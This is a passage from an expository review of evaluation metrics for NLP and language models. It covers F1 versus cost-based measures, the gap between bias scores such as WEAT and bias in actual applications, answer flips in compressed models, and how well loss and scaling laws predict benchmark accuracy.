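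Most of the methods produced only small benchmark gains. On one set of stories, GPT-4o improved by only two or three percentage points, and on another the perspective prompt slightly lowered both models' scores. Such small gains are a weak test of whether theory-of-mind scores matter. Reinforcement learning is the most informative case because it raised Llama's accuracy on the second set of stories from 61% to 81%. In the emotional support tests, the same training significantly lowered Llama's scores for ethical conduct, and participants ranked the trained model's replies first only 11% of the time, against 19% for the original model.

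## Text classification: F1 and the cost of errors

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Most texts have one right label, so researchers can score a classifier by comparing its labels with reference labels and counting the errors, which looks simpler than scoring a translation or a conversation. The standard metrics weight different kinds of error in ways that may have little to do with how much each kind matters to the classifier's users.

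### Two classifiers for urgent messages

Suppose patients send a clinic 10,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent. The clinic wants a program to flag the urgent ones so that a nurse can read them first. The table shows the results of two invented classifiers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and flagged (true positives, TP) | 60 | 90 |
| Not urgent but flagged (false positives, FP) | 20 | 210 |
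| Urgent but not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 10 |
| Not urgent and not flagged (true negatives) | 9,880 | 9,690 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| Macro F1 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Macro recall | 0.80 | 0.94 |

For A, precision is 60 out of 80 flagged messages, and recall is 60 out of 100 urgent ones. F1, the usual version of the F-measure, is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower one:

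F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

This gives 120/180 = 0.67 for A and 180/400 = 0.45 for B. Accuracy, the share of all messages labeled correctly, is nearly useless here because a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, higher than B.

Macro-averaging computes a score for each class and takes the plain average, so the 100 urgent messages count as much as the 9,900 others. F1 on the non-urgent class is 0.997 for A and 0.989 for B, so A still has the higher macro F1, but B has a much higher macro recall.

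To choose between the classifiers, the clinic has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which takes the nurse a minute or two. If a miss is 50 times as bad, A's errors are as bad as 40 × 50 + 20 = 2,020 false alarms, and B's are as bad as 10 × 50 + 210 = 710. If a miss is only five times as bad, the totals are 220 for A and 260 for B. If a miss is as bad as k false alarms, the totals are equal when 40k + 20 = 10k + 210, so k is about 6.3. Above that, the clinic should choose B, even though its F1 is much lower.

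The result also depends on how common urgent messages are. In the next table, each classifier has the same recall as before and flags the same share of non-urgent messages (0.2% for A and 2.1% for B).

| Urgent messages per 10,000 | F1 of A | F1 of B | B is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 6.3 false alarms |
| 500 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.2 false alarms |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.6 false alarms |

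B overtakes A on F1 when about 3.5% of messages are urgent, although neither classifier has changed. Researchers often add examples of a rare class to a test set, which can reverse a ranking by F1.

### What F1 leaves out

Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, first published in 2011, objects that F1 does not count true negatives. If the clinic received a million messages with the same 100 urgent ones, and A made the same 60 errors, A's F1 would still be 0.67, even though the urgent messages would have been much harder to find.

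A system can also get a good F1 by guessing. Powers's example is a part-of-speech tagger that always labels "water" as a noun. It has perfect recall for nouns and a good F1, but it can't tell the noun from the verb. Powers proposes a measure called informedness, which is recall minus the share of negatives that the system wrongly labels positive. It is zero for any system that guesses. In one pair of examples, the two systems have F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.59 but almost the same informedness (0.199 and 0.200). Positives make up 68% of the first system's cases, so a program that labeled everything positive would have a higher F1 than that system, 0.81.

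In a later report, *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) calls the metric unsuitable for most contexts. That seems too strong for uses such as web search. People searching the web don't care how many irrelevant pages the search engine left out, so a metric that ignores true negatives may suit that task well.

Informedness is 0.60 for A and 0.88 for B, but it also makes an implicit assumption about how much each error matters. It always ranks classifiers in the same order as macro recall. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that macro-averaging recall is equivalent to weighting each error in inverse proportion to the frequency of the true class. With 1% of messages urgent, a miss therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms. A clinic that considers a miss only five times as bad as a false alarm would choose the wrong classifier if it relied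 on informedness.

### Metrics chosen without reasons

The choice of metric determines how much each kind of error counts, but researchers often don't justify it. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) checked 42 papers by organizers of classification contests at SemEval, an annual NLP event, and found that only about one in nine gave a sensible reason for their metric. About 74% gave no argument or only a stock phrase such as "As is standard". Another 14% gave a weak argument, typically that the classes were imbalanced, without explaining how the metric would help.

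Fewer than a quarter of the papers gave a formula, and the name alone can be ambiguous. Some researchers compute "macro F1" by averaging the F1 scores of the classes. Others average precision and recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For classifier B the first method gives 0.72 and the second 0.77, and the results can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz cites a team that developed its system with one formula and learned afterwards that the organizers had used the other.

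The choice of metric can also change which system ranks first. In a 2017 contest to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, two of the 37 systems tied for first place on macro recall, with 68.1%. The system in fifth place had 66.9% but was more accurate than either winner. It found between 64% and 70% of the tweets in each class, while one of the winners found 88% of one class and only 51% of another. Opitz argues that the fifth system might be the better choice for someone who doesn't know how common each class will be. Macro recall was a defensible choice for the organizers because it doesn't change when one class becomes more common, which helps in comparing results across data sets. It is less helpful to the clinic, because the best system for the clinic does change when urgent messages become more common.

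### Expected cost and net benefit

Expected cost turns the clinic's calculation into a metric. It is the average cost of a classifier's errors per message:

Expected cost = (cost of a miss × share of urgent messages × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × share of other messages × false alarm rate)

If a miss costs 50, this is 0.202 for A and 0.071 for B. Ferrer recommends dividing the result by the cost of the best policy that ignores the messages' content. Here that policy is to flag nothing, which costs 0.5, so the normalized costs are 0.40 and 0.14. A value above 1 means the clinic would be better off without the classifier. Accuracy is the special case in which all errors cost the same, and B's normalized cost is then 2.2. Researchers can also use the share of urgent messages they expect in practice in the formula, instead of the share in the test set.

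Researchers can also give recall more weight in the F-measure, but this doesn't reliably fix the problem. If a miss counts as much as five false alarms, the weighted F-measure is 0.62 for A and 0.68 for B, even though A's errors cost less at that ratio. Ferrer explains that the F-measure divides the cost of the errors by a quantity that grows with the number of messages flagged, so if two classifiers' errors cost the same, the one that flags more messages scores higher.

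Medical researchers more often use net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false positives from the share of cases that are true positives:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of cases, and t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates net benefit with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Setting t at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Among 894 women, the model correctly flagged 414 malignant tumors and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones, so its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. Performing the major operation on everyone would score 0.43. The difference is equivalent to about 14 more correctly treated cancers per 1,000 women, with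 no extra unnecessary surgery. The model's F1 of 0.82 does not show that its advantage over operating on everyone is this small.

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one to fail both of their tests. The first test is whether true probabilities get the best expected score, and the second is whether a measure either reflects only statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors. The tumor model shows why the first test matters. It had underestimated the risk of cancer, and when the researchers corrected its probabilities, F1 and accuracy fell but net benefit did not.

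### When nobody knows the costs

Nobody can say exactly how many false alarms a missed emergency is worth, but evaluating a system with accuracy or F1 still means weighing one against the other, with the weights set by the metric's formula.

A rough answer is often enough. The clinic only has to decide whether a miss is worse than about six false alarms. For the tumor model, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one at every threshold in that range, so the clinicians did not have to agree on one.

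*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score for such cases, based on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). The Brier score equals the average cost of errors over all possible cost ratios, provided that users set their thresholds to suit their costs. Some of those ratios are absurd, so the paper's version averages only over a plausible range. A single average is convenient, but it can hide the fact that the better classifier depends on the ratio. If the clinic's staff judge a miss to be as bad as anywhere from 3 to 20 false alarms, they need to know that A has the lower error cost at one end of that range and B at the other.

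Expected cost also assumes that each error adds the same amount. If the nurse has time for only 80 messages, B's 300 flags are too many, and the classifiers should be compared by how many urgent messages each puts in its top 80. Flores and colleagues recommend such metrics when people can act on only a fixed number of cases.

### Crisis messages at a telehealth company

*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) measured both how a classifier scored and what happened when staff used it. Cerebral, a US mental health provider, wanted to find chat messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, violence or self-harm. The system first looked for 275 crisis-related words and phrases, then used a simple statistical model to classify the messages that contained any of them. To set the threshold, the researchers asked six clinicians,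 managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, and the group settled on 20.

In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.55% were crisis messages. The system's recall was 0.98 and its precision was 0.66, for an F1 of about 0.79. The daily median time before a specialist reviewed a flagged message ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Before the system was introduced, responses to chat messages took more than nine hours on average.

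Such a large drop is hard to attribute to chance, but the study had no control group, and the nine-hour figure came from an internal analysis of chat messages in general. Several of the researchers worked for Cerebral. The recall figure may be too high, since the team learned of missed crises only when other staff reported them. The study did not measure whether patients came to less harm, and because it followed only one classifier, it can't show whether a higher F1 would have brought a faster response.

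The earlier test on stored messages would have been a poor guide to live performance. Recall was 0.99 but precision was only 0.35, giving an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.49 for flagging every message. Crises made up a third of that test set but 5% of the live messages that contained a crisis term. Adjusting for this difference alone would have predicted a live precision of about 6%, about a tenth of the real figure.

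The adjustment failed because the false alarm rate changed. Swaminathan and colleagues blame the test set, which included messages that patients had sent in the week before a known crisis. Those are hard to tell from crisis messages. This probably explains only part of the change, because most of the non-crisis messages they labeled came from a random sample of messages with crisis terms.

Users may care about speed as well as errors. In *Balancing accuracy and user satisfaction* (2025), changing the prompt raised a model's accuracy at judging the urgency of simulated eye complaints from 74.1% to 94.6%, but response time rose from 0.8 to 7.8 seconds and overall satisfaction fell from 80.3 to 77.9. The overall figure is the unweighted average of two scores. The first fell from 95.5 to 64.0 and the second rose from 65.1 to 91.7, so overall satisfaction would have risen if the second score had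 been given slightly more weight.

### Same accuracy, different answers

Even expected cost can stay the same when a system changes in ways that users notice. Suppose the clinic replaces A with a cheaper version that also finds 60 urgent messages and raises 20 false alarms. If the new version misses ten messages that A found and finds ten that A missed, every metric in the first table stays the same.

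Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that this happens when developers compress language models, for example by storing their numbers with fewer bits. Developers usually check that a compressed model is about as accurate as the original. Dutta and colleagues also counted flips, answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The table gives four of their results, three on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions and one on GSM8K's math word problems.

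| Model | Test | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B, 8-bit | MMLU | 63.0% | 0.0 | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, 4-bit | MMLU | 63.2% | −0.8 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, 8-bit | MMLU | 47.2% | −2.4 | 13.6% |
| Cohere R+, 8-bit | GSM8K | 69.5% | 0.0 | 12.4% |

For Llama 2 70B, this means that about 32 of every 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancel out, even though a random change should spoil a right answer more easily than it fixes a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain that models assign lower confidence to their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. Here, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones, and about half of the changed wrong answers became right.

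Some answers may change even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which also uses flips, cites work that subtracts the changes caused by restarting a model or processing its inputs in different batches. Such noise can't explain much of the result for Llama 2 70B, because a different 8-bit method flipped only 0.3% of the model's answers.

To see whether users would notice, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to 80 two-part requests. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The researchers also read the replies and found that the 4-bit version rambled more and often ignored instructions. For example, when asked to open a story with a given sentence, it left the sentence out.

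This evidence is weaker than the counts of flips. The researchers chose the examples themselves, and some compressed versions of a smaller model scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. They describe flips as a warning that a model's behavior has changed, which may or may not make it worse at a particular job. They write that accuracy may be enough if the job closely resembles the benchmark.

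## Bias scores and biased behaviour in applications

A classifier can have a good overall score and still make more mistakes about some groups than others. A hate-speech detector, for example, might remove more harmless posts in African American English than in other dialects. To check for this, researchers need a working detector and a test set that records which group each post concerns. Many have instead measured bias in a component, usually the word vectors, assuming that less biased vectors lead to fairer applications.

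### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the most common of these metrics, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It adapts a psychological test in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse. WEAT replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity of two word vectors, which is higher for words that appear in similar contexts.

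The test uses two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w) = (average similarity of w to the words in A) − (average similarity of w to the words in B)

Effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

In this invented example, X and Y each contain two jobs, A contains only "he" and B only "she".

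| Word | List | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| physician | X | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| engineer | X | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| secretary | Y | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| nurse | Y | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.30 |

The averages are 0.15 and −0.20, and the standard deviation is 0.192, so the effect size is 0.35/0.192 = 1.82. The maximum effect size is 2, and an effect size of 0 means the two lists have the same average association.

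In word vectors trained on web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. They also tested names from a field experiment in which otherwise identical résumés were 50% more likely to lead to an interview with European American names than with African American ones. The European American names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the word list. The vectors therefore contain an association that matches real discrimination, but this does not show that a program using them would discriminate, or that lowering the effect size would make the program fairer.

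The effect size is also a poor measure of how strong the associations are. If every s in the table shrank to a tenth of its value, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the effect size would still be 1.82. With one word in each target list, the effect size is always 2 or −2 unless the two words have the same s. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

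### Gaps in error rates

Researchers usually measure bias in an application as a difference in performance between groups. The WinoBias test, for example, covers coreference resolution, which means working out who a pronoun refers to. It includes the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and a version with "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both. If a program finds 80% of the correct links in sentences that fit gender stereotypes and 65% in those that don't, it has a recall gap of 15 points.

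Researchers compare a hate speech detector's performance on tweets aimed at men and at women, or on tweets in different dialects. Low recall for a group leaves its members exposed to abuse, while low precision means more of the removed tweets were harmless.

Precision gaps between groups should be interpreted carefully because precision depends on how common hate speech is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, regardless of whom they are aimed at. If half of the tweets aimed at women are hateful but only a fifth of those aimed at men are, its precision is 89% for women and 67% for men, and the 22-point gap is due entirely to the different rates of hate speech.

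### Changing the vectors

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no research confirming that reducing bias in word vectors reduces it in applications. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they tested this by raising and lowering the bias of the vectors in two ways. First, they removed sentences from the training text, dropping ones like "She was a talented housekeeper" to lower the bias or ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" to raise it. Second, they adjusted vectors after training, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and toward "analyst", or the reverse.

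After each change, the researchers recomputed WEAT, trained an application on the new vectors and measured its recall and precision gaps. Using word2vec and fastText vectors, they trained hundreds of models for coreference in English and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. The Spanish tests covered bias against migrants as well as gender bias.

This gave 32 comparisons between a WEAT score and a gap, which they present as scatterplots and describe in words without giving coefficients. No relationship held throughout:

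- In coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was no significant correlation with fastText.
- In English hate-speech detection, there was no overall correlation. For recall, it was moderately positive when they had adjusted finished vectors and moderately negative when they had edited the training text.
- In Spanish, the only positive correlation was in one small subset of the migrant results, and they think it was probably noise.

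The choice of vectors could reverse a gap. Before any changes, the English detector's precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that fastText is harder to debias because it builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word. The vector for "childish" depends on "child" and on every other word containing "ch", so changing a few sentences has unpredictable effects. This can't explain the weak results with word2vec, which doesn't use word fragments.

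### Matching the word lists

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, offer another explanation: the two measurements often concerned different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT list used by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues links men to math and women to the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of vectors and word lists from the application's own test data. For coreference, these were the WinoBias job titles and pronouns. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1.

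| Application gap | Matched word lists | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The coreference result shows that a bias score for word vectors can predict an application's behavior very well. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to choose which words to debias, so the two columns differ in both the debiasing and the measurement. The high correlations apply to vectors in which they had deliberately moved the test's job titles. A developer who knows those words in advance probably has the application's test data too, and could measure the gap directly.

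Even with matched lists, a coreference system using word vectors with a WEAT score of 0 still had an F1 gap of about 0.1. The remaining bias presumably comes from other sources, such as the system's training text.

For hate speech, Katô and Miyao point out that a hateful word doesn't make a tweet hateful, so associations between single words may matter less. They also expected bias in the vectors to push the precision and recall gaps in opposite directions. If a detector links one group's words to hate, it flags more of that group's tweets, which raises recall and lowers precision. Because the correlations are small, they conclude that the results fit this prediction poorly. Yet with matched lists, all eight WEAT correlations with precision and recall gaps have the predicted sign, although only one is significant at the 5% level. There may be a weak link that doesn't show in the F1 gap because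 the two effects largely cancel out.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) gives similar evidence that agreement between intrinsic metrics and application bias depends on measuring both on the same data. One intrinsic metric correlated strongly with application bias when computed on the application's own data set, but had almost no relationship with it when computed on WinoBias (r² = 0.025).

### Contextual models

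In models such as BERT and GPT-2, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared bias metrics on 19 such models. One intrinsic metric, CEAT, extends WEAT to these context-dependent vectors. Another measures how much mentioning a group raises the probability the model assigns to a word such as "happy". A third, StereoSet, counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype.

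To measure bias in applications, the researchers checked how often toxicity detectors wrongly flagged harmless text mentioning each group. They also had models continue Wikipedia sentences about different groups, then used classifiers to score the continuations for toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes. They defined a model's bias on each metric as the variance of its scores across groups.

The 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. Cao and colleagues then tested whether mismatches and flawed test data might explain these results. The table shows the effect of four corrections. The first row averages nine correlations.

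| Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute CEAT with toxic words when the application test is about toxicity | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Compare StereoSet with stereotypes in generated text for the same racial groups | −0.18 | 0.08 |
| Make the same comparison using StereoSet's own sentences as prompts | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Remove prompts about religion that were already loaded, then compare CEAT with sentiment | −0.42 | 0.11 |

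This is the main reply to the claim that such scores are useless. Every correction raised the agreement, so some of the original disagreement came from comparing different things or using bad prompts. Defining bias the same way for both measures helped most. For gender, the correlation between CEAT and toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

The other three corrections only turned negative correlations into correlations near zero. The tests on generated text covered 12 of the 19 models, so a correlation had to reach about 0.58 to be significant, and most of the corrected correlations did not. Katô and Miyao add that none of the 19 models had been debiased. The study therefore tests whether the metrics can rank existing models, not whether lowering a model's score would help.

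The application tests had problems too, because their results depended heavily on a generation setting. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes its output more varied, the share of sentences classified as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. A low correlation between bias scores and application results can therefore come from problems with either metric.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that intrinsic bias metrics for contextual models often disagree with one another, for example when researchers change the template sentences. It recommends combining several metrics and testing the application for bias.

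### Short prompts and realistic uses

Researchers now often test chatbots for bias with short prompts. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results predict bias in the kinds of longer texts people request. They call evaluations based on these longer texts RUTEd, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

Their short test gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female next words for 40 jobs. In the realistic tests, models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the job, a profile of an imaginary product user with the job, or a paragraph for an English learner about someone with the job. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per job for each use and classified each one as male or female by its pronouns.

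They used three measures, two of which are based on each job's male share minus its female share. Neutrality is the average absolute difference, and skew is the average with the sign kept. The third, stereotype, is the share of texts that match the job's usual gender minus the share that don't, averaged across jobs.

Suppose 27 of 30 stories about nurses have a female lead and 24 of 30 stories about engineers have a male lead. The male share minus the female share is −0.8 for nurses and 0.6 for engineers, so neutrality is 0.7, skew is −0.1 and stereotype is 0.7. A model that wrote only about women would have a stereotype score of 0 but the worst possible neutrality score, 1.

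Lum and colleagues tested nine models. The short test requires probabilities that were not available for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the table shows the Spearman correlations between the short test and each use for the other seven, which were versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM.

| Use | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
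| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The short test picked the least biased of the three Llama 2 models in three of nine cases, as many as random guessing would be expected to get. In the first version of the study, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) also used WinoBias sentences as a short test, and the short tests were right in two of nine cases.

With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could have missed a useful relationship for any one measure. The inconsistent signs matter more, because a developer could not know in advance which uses the short test would predict. The result also held for the Llama 2 models when the researchers averaged over ten wordings of the short prompt.

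The realistic tests predicted one another no better. The correlations between pairs of uses, averaged over the three measures, were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A publisher of children's stories would therefore learn little from the results for user profiles. Lum and colleagues did not study readers, so nobody knows whether the more stereotyped stories changed any child's ideas about jobs.

### Question-answering tests and decisions

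Each item in the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) describes a situation involving two people or groups and asks a question about them. The model can choose either of the two or answer that there is not enough information. Some items include the facts needed to choose between the two, and for the rest the correct answer is that there is not enough information. Researchers can report accuracy or a separate bias score, which measures whether a model's answers lean toward stereotypes.

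Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The models' ranking on BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This is plausible, because a model that misreads the passage will get the answer wrong whether or not it relies on a stereotype. A new model's higher BBQ accuracy may therefore mostly reflect better reasoning. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

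Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly, but this could be because "bias" covers several different things. If so, disagreement with other bias tests would not by itself show that BBQ is invalid.

Some short bias tests do seem to predict discriminatory decisions. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) used prompts based on the same psychological test as WEAT. The prompts revealed stereotyped associations in a model that showed no bias on existing benchmarks, and the results correlated with discriminatory decisions by language models.

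Tests that involve decisions can also be artificial. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports BBQ scores alongside results from hiring and housing prompts. Some prompts required models to select one of two candidates, but the models judged the candidates equal in 1,437 responses, 46% of which mentioned demographics or discrimination. Models may treat such an obvious comparison differently from ordinary applications, where a name might be the only clue to someone's background.

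*FairFund-Bench* (2026) had 14 models rate appeals for money, rank them or divide a sum among them. It also varied whether the appeals made demographic differences obvious. Conclusions about bias changed with small differences in the design. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants should therefore test it for bias in ranking, because results from a rating task may not carry over.

### Claims a low score can support

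If the WEAT score for a list of jobs is near zero, a developer can say that, on average, the vectors no longer associate one set of jobs with men more than the other. Individual jobs may still have strong associations that cancel out, and a program using the vectors may still treat men and women differently. Similarly, a low BBQ bias score supports a claim only about answers to BBQ questions under the tested conditions. The interface may also matter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which includes BBQ among its tests, warns against assuming that results from a developer interface apply to the chatbot people use.

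A high bias score is useful mainly as a reason to investigate, because it can suggest which groups and words to test first. It can't measure the size of the gap between groups in an application.

Claims about an application need evidence from that application, and a good score on one metric may not be enough. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) tested a program that ranks job applicants, using nine variants designed to reveal bias. Three common families of metrics, including the share of the original top ten that stayed there, would have indicated no bias. Measures of ranking stability and quality revealed uneven treatment. The top-ten share doesn't change when an applicant drops from second place to ninth, but that applicant misses an interview if the employer interviews only the top five.

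The test set also has to be large enough to detect a gap between groups. If a detector catches 80 of 100 hateful tweets aimed at each of two groups, the measured recall gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to 11 percentage points. Researchers would need about 1,100 hateful tweets per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 80% and 75% recall.

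## Language-model loss and benchmark scores as predictors of other tasks

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers choose its design and training text by training small models first. They measure how well the small models predict text and use the results to forecast the large model's benchmark scores. Buyers then use the benchmark scores to forecast how well the model will do their own work, but both forecasts can be wrong.

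### Loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear gives the probability of the whole text (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *An Overview of Language Models*). If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the text has a probability of 0.01.

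Loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the loss:

Loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.8) / 4 = 4.61 / 4 = 1.15

Perplexity = e^1.15 = 3.16

A perplexity of about 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. Loss is easy to measure because the text itself is the answer key. But every token counts equally, so a model can lower its loss by predicting punctuation better, much as a speech recognizer can lower its word error rate by correctly recognizing words that a search program ignores.

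### From compute to loss to accuracy

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the exponent as −0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 = 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The gain is small, but the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers extrapolate from cheap models to expensive ones. The most common formula today uses the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), p, and the amount of training text, d:

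Loss = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

Developers fit the other five values to small models. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became.

The second step converts loss to benchmark accuracy, usually with an S-shaped curve that starts at the accuracy of random guessing. In an invented four-choice test, accuracy might be

0.25 + 0.70 / (1 + e^(5 × (loss − 2.5)))

Lowering the loss from 3.4 to 3.1 raises accuracy only from 26% to 28%, but lowering it from 2.8 to 2.5 raises accuracy from 38% to 60%. It is therefore hard to predict where the curve becomes steep from small models whose accuracy is still close to chance.

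The two steps work well for averages. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues used 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They could predict two larger training runs' average error over a set of benchmarks from experiments that took 20 times less compute.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicted accuracy on individual benchmarks in two steps, first predicting the loss on each benchmark's answers and then predicting accuracy from that loss. The average error was 3.8 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4.2 points for one with 13 billion. When the researchers skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from the size of the model and its training data, the error exceeded 30 points. The intermediate step may not always be necessary, since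 *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a simple law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from compute.

### Equal loss, different results

Two models can have the same loss but differ in what they can do. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated text from a random grammar so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained models to fill in missing words, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify hidden grammatical categories from the models' internal representations.

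| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm task results | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had a perfect loss but the worst results. That model and one deliberately trained to do badly are artificial cases, but Liu and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary training. Larger models beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three kinds of generated text. Results also kept improving when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

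Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training gradually favors "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, and that these solutions transfer better to other tasks. In their experiments, flatter models did perform better on other tasks. Loss therefore cannot fully determine task performance, but the experiments don't show how often this matters in practice. The models were close to the lowest possible loss, which models trained on real text rarely reach, and the gain from model size was smallest on the most realistic text.

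### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the difficulty to the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other 0.6 is split evenly among the three wrong answers, but wrong if one of them gets all 0.6, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

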